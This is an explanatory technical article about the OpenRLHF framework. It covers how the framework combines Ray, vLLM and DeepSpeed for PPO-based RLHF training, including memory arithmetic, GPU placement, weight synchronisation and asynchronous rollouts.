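# OpenRLHF: how Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed are combined to train language models with reinforcement learning

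## What is OpenRLHF, and who builds it?

OpenRLHF is an open-source framework for training large language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenRLHF is mainly for running that last stage, which uses several large models at once, usually on many GPUs. The project began in 2023. A loose group of engineers and researchers, centred on Jian Hu, maintains it.

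The group built OpenRLHF largely by joining existing systems. Ray is a library for running Python programs across many machines, and OpenRLHF uses it to start each model on its GPUs and coordinate the work. vLLM is an engine for generating text quickly. It stores the intermediate results of attention in small blocks so that little GPU memory is wasted. DeepSpeed, from Microsoft, is a training library that can split a model's training state across GPUs. OpenRLHF loads models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose format is the usual one for openly released models.

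### One training step

OpenRLHF's default algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the model. It works with four models:

- The actor is the language model in training.
- The reward model is frozen, and gives each finished response a single score.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the actor as it was before training.
- The critic, which also trains, estimates the reward to expect from a partly written response.

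*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides a training step into four stages. In the first, the rollout, the actor uses vLLM to generate responses to a batch of prompts, and the system records the probability the actor gave each response. In the second, the reward model scores the responses, the reference model computes the probability it would have given them, and the critic supplies its estimates. In the third, the system uses these results to judge each token. In the fourth, it updates the actor and the critic.

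The quantity that the actor should maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is the actor's response, and $R_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that response under the actor, whose parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and responses. The logarithm of the ratio is positive when the actor assigns a response a higher probability than the reference model does. Its average over the actor's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the size of the penalty for this divergence.

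The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without the penalty, training can push the actor toward text that reads badly despite scoring well. Small shifts add up over a long response. If the actor makes each of 1,000 tokens 5% more probable than the reference model does, the log-ratio for the whole response is about 49. With $\beta=0.01$, the value in the project's sample command, the penalty is about 0.49.

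One score for a whole response leaves a problem of credit, since the actor chose hundreds of tokens to earn it. The critic addresses this. Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus the text before token $t$, $V(s_t)$ for the critic's estimate at that point, and $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$ after the drift penalty. Then $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ measures whether the token left things better or worse than the critic expected. The token's advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and later ones,

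$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the later surprises get.

PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest, within a limit. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current actor divided by its probability under the actor that wrote it. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_t\right)\right]$$

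With $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective gives the actor no further reward for raising a good token's probability by more than 20%. This limit matters because each rollout is used for several updates. The sample command on OpenRLHF's package page collects 1,024 responses and trains on them 128 at a time, so by the last of the eight updates the actor differs slightly from the model that wrote the responses. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate $V(s_t)$ and the return $A_t+V(s_t)$.

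(The 2025 paper adds the actor's objective and the critic's error into one "total loss", both with plus signs. Taken literally that cannot be right, since training should raise the first and lower the second. Little hangs on it: the actor and the critic are separate networks, and the sample command gives them separate learning rates.)

### Why four models were a problem

Training with the Adam optimizer in the usual mixed precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weights, two for the gradients, and twelve for a full-precision copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages. A frozen model needs only the two bytes for its weights. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the actor and the critic take 112 GB each and the two frozen models take 14 GB each, for a total of 252 GB. The NVIDIA A800 GPUs that the developers used in their early speed tests hold 80 GB each,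 and the closely related A100 holds at most 80 GB. With 70 billion parameters each, the four models need more than 2.5 TB. These totals exclude the working memory for training and generation.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, objected to how existing tools handled this. TRL (Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library), ColossalChat and DeepSpeed-Chat all placed the four models on the same GPUs, which became inefficient beyond 70 billion parameters. TRL could save memory by merging the actor and the critic, or by training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. But they argued that both shortcuts can reduce quality, and that a merged critic cannot start from the reward model's weights, although that was the recommended practice. Systems based on Megatron, NVIDIA's library for splitting very large models, could handle models of this size. But Megatron did not work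 directly with Hugging Face models, and supporting each new architecture meant rewriting a lot of code.

OpenRLHF's May 2024 README presented these complaints in a table that compared it with its competitors using ticks and crosses. Only OpenRLHF got a tick for training all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s. DeepSpeed-Chat got a cross for ease of use because of bugs in its Hybrid Engine, which switches the actor between training and generation. Since the developers were rating their own competitors, the table is weak evidence about those projects but good evidence of what the developers were trying to fix.

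Some runs no longer need all four models. OpenRLHF now also offers algorithms such as REINFORCE++ and GRPO, which need no critic. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the reference model, and a short function can replace the reward model when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. A run with all three changes has only one large model, the actor.

### From OpenLLaMA2 to OpenRLHF

The GitHub repository was created on 30 July 2023 as OpenLLMAI/OpenLLaMA2, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Judging only by the name, the project probably started as a way to train Meta's Llama 2 models, which had been released twelve days earlier. By May 2024 the developers had renamed the repository OpenRLHF, and in July 2024 the GitHub organisation's name also changed from OpenLLMAI to OpenRLHF. In the project's acknowledgements, the developers thank ColossalChat and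 DeepSpeed-Chat, whose code design they consulted in the early stages. Both are among the systems that the 2024 paper criticised.

It is hard to establish what OpenLLMAI was, including who founded it and whether it ever had a legal form. Its Hugging Face page describes it as a community, gives its interests as "LLM data/model/infrastructure/evaluation", and lists nine members, three datasets from October 2023 and no public models. The activity feed links members to papers on RWKV-7 and Kimi k1.5, language models from other groups, so at least some of them had work elsewhere. The May 2024 README adds a copyright line in OpenLLMAI's name and an "official" contact address that begins with "xianyuai", presumably that of the contributor who signs as Xianyu.

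The README's 2023 citation names eight authors, only four of whom (Hu, Xibin Wu, Xianyu and Weixun Wang) are also authors of the 2025 paper. That paper lists who contributed to each of 17 categories of work. Hu is listed in 11 of them and is alone in five, including the PPO implementation, the central controller and the documentation. Wu and Songlin Jiang worked with Hu on integrating Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed, and Kaichao You of the vLLM team helped with the vLLM part. Zilin Zhu, of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, worked on ring attention, a way of dividing long sequences among GPUs. Xianyu and Haoran Wang handled supervised learning, Jason Klein Liu of Ubiquant implemented GRPO, and Haotian Xu built the asynchronous agent training with Hu.

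Commit counts support this. Ecosyste.ms lists 852 commits by 41 people, and its measure of how evenly the commits are spread among them implies that one person, whom it does not name, made 414.

OpenRLHF's developers say they have little funding. In 2025 Hu and colleagues described the project as "community-driven" and "without dedicated economic support", and warned that new features might arrive later than in commercial frameworks. In the README of May 2026, the developers ask for donations through Open Collective and thank Netmind.AI for GPU time to develop ring attention. Some contributors work for employers in the field, but it is unclear from the paper whether any of them did this work on company time. The backlog of issues is one sign of thin staffing. Enterprise DNA's directory entry *OpenRLHF*, which is based on GitHub data, listed 317 open issues in November 2026 and a median wait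 of about 50 days for a first reply.

### Two papers under one title

The paper changed so much between 2024 and 2025 that a citation to "the OpenRLHF paper" is ambiguous. Both texts share one arXiv record, where the fifth version, from July 2025, replaced the original text. A sixth version followed in October, and the 2025 text also appeared in November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

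| | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv versions | 1 to 4 (20 May to 24 November 2024) | 5 and 6 (4 July and 9 October 2025) |
| Authors | Six in the project's early citation, seven in its later one | Fifteen |
| Main problem | Scheduling four models beyond 70 billion parameters | Slow generation of long reasoning, and tools too complex for newcomers |
| Systems in the speed tests | DeepSpeed-Chat | verl, TRL and DeepSpeed-Chat |
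| Largest model size in the speed tests | 70 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |

The conference version of the OpenRLHF paper by Hu and colleagues lists fifteen authors, but the publisher's record omits Zilin Zhu and adds "Ray-based" to the title.

The change of subject follows a change in the field. By 2025 many groups were training models to reason at length, using rewards from automatic checks instead of a model of human preferences. Generation had come to take up most of the running time, often more than 90% according to the 2025 text. The rewrite does not update the evidence on very large models, so the 2024 text is still the source for claims about models with 70 billion parameters.

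### Users and influence

The project now describes OpenRLHF as the first RLHF framework built on both Ray and vLLM. The 2025 paper describes it more broadly as the first open-source RLHF architecture based on Ray. Both claims come from the developers, and neither appears in the README of May 2024. By these dates, OpenRLHF came before verl, now one of its main rivals, whose founding paper came out in September 2024. Neither the README nor the paper discusses other frameworks that might have been first.

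The list of users also comes from the project, and it has changed over time. The 2025 paper lists Google, ByteDance, Baidu, NVIDIA, Tencent and Meituan, among others. The README of May 2026 lists Google first but omits NVIDIA and Meituan, and by October the package page had dropped Google as well. No version describes what any company does with the software, so "using" could mean anything from running a production system to one researcher's experiment. The project's news list gives more specific examples from teaching and research. Carnegie Mellon University taught RLHF with OpenRLHF in a spring 2025 course on language processing, and a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used it to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 training on small models. Other researchers extended its code into LMM-R1, for models that take images, and MARTI, for systems of several agents.

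OpenRLHF is credited as an influence by verl, which its documentation describes as a framework for reinforcement learning on language models and an open-source implementation of the HybridFlow paper. A copy of verl's README on GitHub states that it "is inspired by the design of Nemo-Aligner, Deepspeed-chat and OpenRLHF". This credit is shared with two other systems and is less specific than the 2025 paper's account, in which verl and three other frameworks acknowledged OpenRLHF's distributed design and its use of Ray. The two projects are also linked through Xibin Wu, a co-author of the HybridFlow paper.

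Development continues, and the latest release found is 0.11.2, which Enterprise DNA dates to 14 September 2026. The repository's GitHub stars, a rough sign of interest, rose from about 6,000 in April 2025 to 10,152 in November 2026. The 2025 paper listed the lack of support for models that take images as a limitation, and version 0.10 added that support in April 2026. The package page advertises Molt, a new training backend that the developers call "more powerful than DeepSpeed" and intend for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

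## How does OpenRLHF divide the GPUs and fit training into memory?

OpenRLHF users have to decide which GPUs each model gets and what each of those GPUs stores. Ray assigns the GPUs to the models, and DeepSpeed is mainly responsible for fitting the models into memory.

### How Ray assigns GPUs

OpenRLHF runs each model as a group of Ray actors. A Ray actor is a long-lived worker, not the actor model that RLHF trains. As Ray's *Actors* explains, each one runs in its own Python process and keeps its state between calls. This suits a large model because each process loads its part of the weights once and then handles requests for the rest of the run. Calls to one Ray actor run in order, but different Ray actors work in parallel, so the reward model and the reference model can process the same responses at the same time.

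Placement groups determine where these processes go. A placement group is a list of bundles, and a bundle is a set of resources on one machine, such as one GPU and one CPU. According to Ray's *Placement groups*, Ray reserves either every bundle or none. Without this rule, two jobs on a busy cluster could each take half of the GPUs they need and wait forever for the other half.

For each model, the user tells OpenRLHF's launcher how many machines to use and how many GPUs per machine, and the launcher starts one process per GPU. The code in OpenRLHF's *Multi-node Training* requests a whole GPU for each process when a model has its own GPUs, and a quarter of a GPU when models share a placement group, so Ray can put up to four such processes on one GPU. Ray uses the fraction only to track how much of each GPU is allocated. It does not limit how much memory a process takes, so the models sharing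 a GPU still have to fit in its memory together. In the four-GPU example in vLLM's *rlhf colocate*, each GPU runs one training process, which requests 0.4 of the GPU, alongside half of a vLLM engine that spans two GPUs.

Separate groups also let users mix GPU types. OpenRLHF's multi-node guide describes putting the reference model on older V100s and the other models on A100s, although users have to edit the launch code to do this.

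In the design that Hu and colleagues described in 2024, each of the four models could have its own GPUs, and vLLM could have others. Users could use fewer GPUs by putting the actor with the reference model, and the critic with the reward model. Hu and colleagues call this "merging", but the models remain separate networks that share GPUs, unlike TRL's merged actor and critic. Each pair contains one model in training and one frozen model, so no GPU has to hold optimizer state for two models. A run can also have several reward models, because each is another group of processes. Hu and colleagues suggest using separate ones for usefulness and harmfulness.

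A program also has to call these groups in the right order. In April 2025 the developers rewrote the code around a single controller. In a post on the vLLM blog that month, they described it as a central Ray actor that manages the whole training run. The main advantage is probably simplicity, since one process contains the training loop. In the 2025 text, Hu and colleagues criticise general reinforcement learning frameworks with several controllers, because communication between the processes is complex and hard for newcomers to learn.

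### How ZeRO-3 splits a model

The simplest way to train on several GPUs is data parallelism, in which each GPU works on different examples but stores a full copy of everything. Every GPU then needs the full 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, however many GPUs there are. DeepSpeed's Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) removes the duplicate copies in three stages, which DeepSpeed's *ZeRO* defines by what they split:

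- Stage 1 splits the optimizer state.
- Stage 2 also splits the 16-bit gradients.
- Stage 3, or ZeRO-3, also splits the 16-bit weights.

OpenRLHF's PPO examples use ZeRO-3. With $n$ GPUs, each stores $16/n$ bytes per parameter, so the same 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 GB on each of four GPUs.

No GPU can run a layer with only a quarter of its weights, so the GPUs have to exchange them as training proceeds:

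1. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs send one another their pieces of its weights. Each GPU briefly has the whole layer.
2. Each GPU runs the layer on its own examples and then releases the pieces that belong to the others.
3. In the backward pass, the GPUs gather each layer again, this time from last to first, and compute gradients. They average these gradients, and each GPU keeps only the part that matches its own share of the weights.
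4. Each GPU uses Adam to update its own share.

DeepSpeed fetches weights shortly before they are needed. By default, it lets a GPU hold up to a billion gathered parameters, or 2 GB, before releasing them. That is enough for one layer of Llama 2 70B, whose 80 layers each have fewer than a billion parameters.

ZeRO-3 saves memory but requires more communication. In ordinary data parallelism, the GPUs move about two values per parameter in each step, one to combine the gradients and one to distribute the averages. In ZeRO-3 they move about three, because they gather the weights twice and combine the gradients once. DeepSpeed (2021) reported this 50% overhead when it announced ZeRO-3 Offload, and said that overlapping communication with computation could hide nearly all of the extra traffic. That probably requires a fast network and enough computation per layer to cover the transfers.

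### Adam offload, and 70 billion parameters on 16 GPUs

ZeRO-3 alone does not save enough memory when the model is large and the GPUs are few. With Adam offload, DeepSpeed keeps the optimizer state in CPU memory and runs the Adam update on the CPU. This removes 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter from the GPU, but it slows the update and requires data to move between GPU and CPU each time. OpenRLHF therefore advises users to turn Adam offload off when they have enough memory. In 2024 Hu and colleagues emphasised that the freed memory allows larger batches, which make computation more efficient and reduce ZeRO's communication overhead.

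The 2024 paper combines all of these options in a launch command for a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s. The actor and the reference model share four GPUs, and the critic and the reward model share another four. Four vLLM engines use the remaining eight, with two GPUs each. Without this sharing, the same settings would need 24 GPUs.

The actor's training state comes to

$$70\text{ billion}\times 16\text{ bytes}=1{,}120\text{ GB}$$

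Split over four GPUs, this is 280 GB each, but an A100 has only 80 GB. Adam offload moves 840 GB to CPU memory and leaves 280 GB in total, or 70 GB per GPU, which barely fits. The reference model shares these GPUs, and its 140 GB of weights would add 35 GB to each, bringing the total to 105 GB per GPU. The command therefore also offloads the reference and reward models to CPU memory. The same arithmetic applies to the critic and the reward model.

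This count assumes that the gradients stay on the GPU, but with offloading they mostly move to the CPU. DeepSpeed's description of the offload setting mentions only optimizer state and optimizer computation. But according to the same documentation, offloading in ZeRO-3 keeps all the savings of an earlier system, ZeRO-Offload, which moved gradients too. The paper on that system, *ZeRO Offload*, concludes that the best division puts gradients, optimizer state and the optimizer's computation on the CPU, and leaves the weights and the forward and backward passes on the GPU. ZeRO-3 copies gradients from GPU to CPU during the backward pass, according to the description of a later fix that makes the copy faster, DeepSpeed's *fix(zero3): async grad offload + pinned offload buffers by default*.

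So the actor's persistent memory use is probably closer to 35 GB per GPU than 70 GB. On paper, the reference model could then stay on the GPU too, for a total of 70 GB. But the remaining 10 GB would have to hold the gathered layers, the gradients on their way to the CPU and all the intermediate results of training, so offloading the frozen models is still sensible.

Much of the memory load has moved from the GPUs to the CPUs. The two optimizers need 1,680 GB of CPU memory and the two frozen models need 280 GB, so the run needs nearly 2 TB before counting gradients. DeepSpeed's 2021 announcement described a more extreme example of the same approach, in which a model with over 40 billion parameters was trained on a single 32 GB GPU with 1.5 TB of CPU memory.

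vLLM's half of the cluster is tight too. Two GPUs share 140 GB of weights, which leaves at most 10 GB on each for everything else. The paper's timings for 70 billion parameters come from a roomier layout, with 32 A800 GPUs and four of them for each vLLM engine. The 16-GPU command looks feasible, but with very little to spare. OpenRLHF's multi-node guide now uses the same division of 16 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model, where the actor's weights and gradients take only 8 GB per GPU, and it leaves the frozen models on the GPUs.

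### Fitting long sequences

The figures so far cover the memory a model needs before it processes any text. Training also has to store intermediate results, which grow with the number of tokens.

Sample packing saves memory and computation by removing padding. Responses differ in length, and the usual way to batch them is to pad each one to the length of the longest. Four responses of 200, 400, 400 and 1,000 tokens then take up 4,000 positions, half of them empty. Packing joins the four into one row of 2,000 tokens, and the attention code keeps them from affecting one another. OpenRLHF's *Performance Tuning* recommends packing for every run.

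By 2025 OpenRLHF had two more ways to divide the work. One is tensor parallelism in training, in which several GPUs compute each layer together. ZeRO-3 splits what the GPUs store, but each GPU still computes every layer in full for its own examples. Users of many earlier tensor-parallel systems had to specify where the GPUs needed to exchange results for each model architecture. DeepSpeed's automatic tensor parallelism works this out for Hugging Face models.

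The other is ring attention, which splits a single long sequence. If two GPUs share a sequence, each takes half of the tokens. Attention lets every token use all the tokens before it, so a GPU also needs the keys and values (the stored data that attention reads) from the other half. The GPUs pass these around a ring in blocks, computing with one block while the next is being sent. OpenRLHF's *Sequence Parallelism (RingAttention)* recommends this when a sequence is too long for one GPU, typically above 8,000 tokens. For shorter sequences, the extra communication isn't worth it. The main example in OpenRLHF's *Hybrid Engine* allows sequences of up to 74,240 tokens and splits them over two GPUs.

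(The 2025 text describes the combination of tensor, data and sequence parallelism as "3D parallelism". DeepSpeed's 2021 announcement used the same term for data, model and pipeline parallelism, where pipeline parallelism means giving different layers to different GPUs. The two should not be confused when comparing frameworks.)

### The idle GPUs

Giving generation and training separate GPUs has an obvious drawback. The actor cannot train on responses that vLLM has not written yet, and in the basic scheme vLLM waits for the updated actor before it writes more. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the GPUs run vLLM, and generation takes a fraction $g$ of the time. The share of GPUs at work, on average, is

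$$fg+(1-f)(1-g)$$

In the 16-GPU layout, $f$ is one half, so half of the GPU time is idle whatever $g$ is. For example, if generation takes 80% of the time, the vLLM GPUs are idle for 20% of the time and the others for 80%. OpenRLHF's *Architecture Foundation* similarly estimates that such a setup wastes roughly half of the available GPU time.

Hu and colleagues argued in 2024 that colocating all the models on the same GPUs was worse than spreading them out, though they granted that spreading them out might seem to reduce GPU utilisation. Colocation left too little memory for generation, so the system could write only a few responses at a time. Generation is limited mainly by how fast a GPU reads its memory, and larger batches make much better use of each read. Using separate GPUs also meant splitting models less and moving weights to and from the CPU less.

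### OpenRLHF's Hybrid Engine

OpenRLHF's Hybrid Engine, which is unrelated to DeepSpeed-Chat's, puts all the models and vLLM on the same GPUs after all. What makes this workable is sleep mode, in which each side gives up most of its memory while the other works:

1. vLLM generates the responses. Most of the GPU memory is available to it, because DeepSpeed has moved its training state out.
2. vLLM releases its memory. vLLM Ascend's *Sleep Mode Guide*, written for the version of vLLM that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, explains that this frees the cache of keys and values and can also move the weights out.
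3. DeepSpeed loads its state back onto the GPUs, and the models score the responses and train.
4. DeepSpeed releases its memory again, and vLLM receives the actor's new weights.

(OpenRLHF's guide lists the weight transfer before the training phase. Since training produces the new weights, the transfer has to come after it and before the next rollout.)

Sleep mode returns the optimizer state to the GPU, which then runs Adam at full speed, whereas Adam offload keeps the state in CPU memory and runs the update on the CPU.

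Four models of equal size on eight 80 GB GPUs together need roughly 36 bytes per parameter, or 4.5 GB on each GPU for every billion parameters in each model. With Adam offload, this falls to about 12 bytes, or 1.5 GB, if the gradients stay on the GPUs. The table's last column gives the share of GPU memory that OpenRLHF suggests reserving for vLLM.

| Parameters per model | Training state per GPU | With Adam offload | Suggested share for vLLM |
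|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 36 GB | 12 GB | 0.6 |
| 13 billion | 58.5 GB | 19.5 GB | 0.5 |
| 34 billion | 153 GB | 51 GB | 0.4, or consider separate GPUs |
| 70 billion | 315 GB | 105 GB | Separate GPUs preferred |

On eight 80 GB GPUs, the training state and vLLM's 48 GB add up to 84 GB per GPU at 8 billion parameters, so they fit only if they take turns. At 34 billion, they also need Adam offload. At 70 billion, the models don't fit even with Adam offload and vLLM's memory freed. Offloading the gradients too would reduce the total to 70 GB, again leaving little spare memory. On 16 GPUs, each figure halves, so 70 billion parameters is not a fixed limit for colocation.

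### Why the advice changed

The project now recommends the Hybrid Engine for most workloads, and its tuning guide lists separate GPUs as a "fallback" for very large models and mixed hardware. In 2024 it advised the reverse, because models sharing the GPUs left too little room for generation. That reasoning may have been right at the time, but the models no longer have to stay on the GPUs during generation. DeepSpeed added functions for moving model, optimizer and engine state to the CPU on 27 September 2024 (commit *Add APIs to offload states of model, optimizer, and engine*), four months after the first version of the OpenRLHF paper.

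Smaller workloads probably helped as well. The main example in the Hybrid Engine guide trains a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with no critic and with a short program instead of a reward model. The memory shortage that motivated the 2024 design is hardly a problem in this setup. It is a problem at 70 billion parameters and above, and the project still recommends separate GPUs for models of that size.

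None of these guides compares timings for the two layouts, so the recommendation is based on the developers' experience and the argument about idle time. The guides also differ on what to do when a run exceeds its memory. The package page lists turning off colocation first, while the tuning guide lists it last, after packing, smaller batches, a smaller memory share for vLLM, and Adam offload. The tuning guide's order seems better for a small cluster, which may have no spare GPUs to move a model to.

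*Collocated Mode*, a page in the documentation of another reinforcement learning framework, RLinf, lists two drawbacks of colocation: each component often needs code for offloading and reloading, and a few slow responses lengthen the whole run. Separate GPUs solve the second problem only if generation and training also overlap, because otherwise training still waits for the last response. With overlap, vLLM has to keep running while the actor trains, so OpenRLHF does not allow vLLM's sleep mode in that setting, and vLLM again needs its own GPUs.

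## How does vLLM generate responses, and how do updated weights reach it?

vLLM and DeepSpeed each keep their own copy of the actor, whether they have separate GPUs or take turns on the same ones. vLLM writes the responses with its copy, DeepSpeed trains the other, and the system then has to copy the new weights back into vLLM.

### Why generation is slow

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the GPU must read all the model's weights from its memory. It also reads the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens, which vLLM stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. For a single sequence, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic.

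Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and in each layer every token has a key and a value of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number:

$$2\times 32\times 4{,}096\times 2\text{ bytes}=524{,}288\text{ bytes}$$

That is about 0.5 MB per token, or about 1 GB for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. The weights take 14 GB, so an 80 GB A100 has room for about 60 such sequences at most.

Generating more sequences at once raises throughput because they share each read of the weights. An A100 reads about 2 TB per second. With one sequence, reading the weights takes 7 milliseconds and yields one token, so the limit is about 140 tokens per second. With 60 sequences averaging 1,024 tokens, the GPU reads 14 GB of weights and 32 GB of cache in 23 milliseconds to produce 60 tokens, or about 2,600 per second. If other models occupied half of the GPU's memory, only 24 sequences would fit, and the rate would fall to about 1,800.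 This memory shortage led the developers to reject colocation in 2024.

Longer responses take more cache, so fewer fit in memory at once, and generating each new token requires reading more of the cache. The total amount read therefore grows with the square of the response length, as Hu and colleagues noted in 2024. Generating a 2,048-token response with Llama 2 7B requires about 1 TB of cache reads, and a response twice as long requires about 4 TB. Llama 2 70B is ten times larger but needs less cache per token, about 0.33 MB, because groups of its attention heads share keys and values. Even so, the 16-GPU layout for 70 billion parameters leaves each vLLM engine at most 20 GB for its cache, enough for about 30 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

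Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning libraries, gives vLLM's speed on one H100 GPU as about 6,300 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,200 for a 32-billion-parameter model. At those rates, 512 responses of 2,000 tokens take about 3 minutes with the smaller model, and 512 responses of 32,000 tokens take 3.7 hours with the larger. The survey uses the same speed for a given model whatever the response length, so its times for long responses are probably too low.

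### What vLLM does about it

vLLM uses PagedAttention to fit more sequences into the cache. A simpler engine reserves one continuous stretch of memory for each sequence, big enough for the longest response it allows. If the limit is 2,048 tokens and a response ends after 512, three quarters of that space stays empty. vLLM instead divides the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and gives a sequence another block only when it needs one. A table records where the blocks are, so they don't have to be next to each other. Only the last block of each sequence can have empty space. In the 2025 text, Hu and colleagues put the waste at under 4%.

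Sequences can also share blocks. Algorithms such as GRPO generate several responses to each prompt, and these can all use one copy of the prompt's keys and values. Hu and colleagues cite savings of up to 55% from sharing, but the savings are much smaller for long reasoning responses. With eight responses to a 500-token prompt, sharing saves 44% of the cache if each response has 500 tokens, but only 5% if each has 8,000.

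vLLM uses continuous batching to keep the batch full, so it can replace a finished response with a waiting prompt at the next token. Without continuous batching, an engine starts a group of responses together and waits for the longest to finish before it starts more. The technique stops helping near the end of a rollout, when no prompts are waiting and only a few long responses are still running on the GPUs.

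Tensor parallelism splits one copy of the model across several GPUs, which is necessary when the weights don't fit on one. It also frees some memory for the cache. Two GPUs have at most 132 GB left between them if each holds its own copy of Llama 2 7B, and 146 GB if they share one. But the GPUs have to exchange results in every layer for every token. OpenRLHF advises users to split the model over as few GPUs as possible.

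(The 2025 text also credits vLLM with CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded series of GPU operations with little overhead. OpenRLHF's sample commands set `enforce_eager`, which turns them off.)

### One weight synchronisation

When vLLM has its own GPUs, the new weights reach it through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. For example, the query matrix of one layer in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and takes up 34 MB. ZeRO-3 might split this matrix over four training GPUs, while vLLM runs on two other GPUs with tensor parallelism.

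1. The training GPUs combine their 8.4 MB pieces, so that the first of them briefly has the whole matrix.
2. The first training process sends the matrix's name, number format and shape to the vLLM workers. Each worker allocates an empty 34 MB tensor.
3. The training process broadcasts the matrix over NCCL, and both workers receive all of it.
4. Each worker passes the matrix to vLLM's weight loader, which copies the half that this worker needs into the running model.
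5. The workers delete their temporary copies, and the process repeats for the next parameter.

The 2024 text says the transfer uses NCCL and vLLM's weight loader. The receiving steps described here are based on the example code in vLLM's *rlhf utils*. OpenRLHF's code is probably similar, since a related vLLM example refers readers to OpenRLHF for a "production-ready implementation". The first step is necessary in some form because under ZeRO-3 no GPU has a complete matrix to send.

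vLLM arranges weights differently from Transformers. For instance, it joins the query, key and value matrices into one. Its weight loader already handles these differences when it reads a model from disk, so OpenRLHF can simply send parameters under their Hugging Face names. Sending one parameter at a time also saves memory. Llama 2 70B has 140 GB of weights, but its largest matrix takes only about 0.5 GB.

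One of the method's two inefficiencies is the fixed overhead of each broadcast, since Llama 2 7B needs 291 of them. Packing many parameters into one large buffer reduces this overhead. Hugging Face lists a delay of 100 to 500 milliseconds for ordinary NCCL broadcasts and about 20 milliseconds for verl's packed ones. The second figure is doubtful for a whole model, since moving 14 GB in 20 milliseconds would require 700 GB per second.

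The other inefficiency is that every vLLM worker receives the full model, even if it keeps only part of it. With eight-way tensor parallelism, each worker needs only an eighth of what it receives. In August 2026, vLLM (2026) described a transfer method that avoids this. The method records which slices the weight loader takes from each tensor, then cuts the tensors on the training side so that each worker receives only its own part.

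For years, each framework's developers wrote their own version of this transfer. OpenRLHF's developers, for example, had users add a custom class to vLLM's workers. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) described the resulting code as ad hoc and duplicated, and introduced a standard interface to replace it.

### When both engines share a GPU

In OpenRLHF's Hybrid Engine, the training process and the vLLM worker run on the same GPU, but they are separate processes and normally can't read each other's memory. CUDA IPC (inter-process communication) lets them share GPU memory. The training process creates a handle, a small description of where a tensor is in GPU memory, and sends it to the vLLM worker. According to vLLM's *IPC Engine*, the worker uses the handle to rebuild the tensor and reads directly from the trainer's memory.

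In code OpenRLHF's developers published on the vLLM blog in 2025, each worker receives tensor handles labelled by GPU, picks those for its own GPU, and passes the tensors to the same weight loader. The training process has to keep each tensor in place until the worker finishes with it.

When training and vLLM share GPUs, the weights don't have to travel to another set of GPUs. With ZeRO-3, the training GPUs still have to gather each matrix before the loader can copy what vLLM needs, so Hugging Face understates the work when it calls this synchronisation "essentially free".

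(OpenRLHF's Hybrid Engine commands set the synchronisation backend to `nccl`, although the developers' post describes CUDA IPC for this mode. The setting probably allows both routes.)

### Training while vLLM generates

By default, OpenRLHF alternates between generation and training. Since version 0.8.0 (May 2025), it can also run them at the same time on separate GPUs. vLLM puts finished batches into a queue, and the actor trains on batches from that queue. If generation takes 60 seconds and training takes 40, alternating takes 100 seconds per step, while overlapping takes about 60. With overlapping, the training GPUs are idle for a third of the time, so the user still has to balance the two groups of GPUs.

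The drawback is that the actor trains off-policy, on responses from an older version of itself. Suppose vLLM generates the first batch with version 0 of the actor. While the actor trains on that batch to become version 1, vLLM generates the second batch, still with version 0. The responses in the second batch are therefore one version old when the actor trains on them.

The queue has a fixed size, which limits how far vLLM can run ahead of training. According to OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, the default size of one batch gives a lag of about one step. A longer queue keeps the GPUs busier when generation times vary, but its responses are older when training uses them.

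One step of lag can be small. The guide's example generates eight responses to each of 128 prompts and uses all 1,024 in a single update, so one step of lag is one update. By comparison, the last of the eight updates in the synchronous PPO command uses responses that are seven updates old. The developers' term for the Hybrid Engine, "strictly on-policy", fits the start of training on a rollout better than the end. They use it because every rollout starts with the latest weights.

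### Two versions in one response

Basic asynchronous training still has to interrupt generation to update vLLM's weights. vLLM cannot safely change them in the middle of a batch, so the update waits for the responses in progress, and one very long response can delay everything. Partial rollout removes this wait by having vLLM pause unfinished requests, load the new weights, and resume where it stopped.

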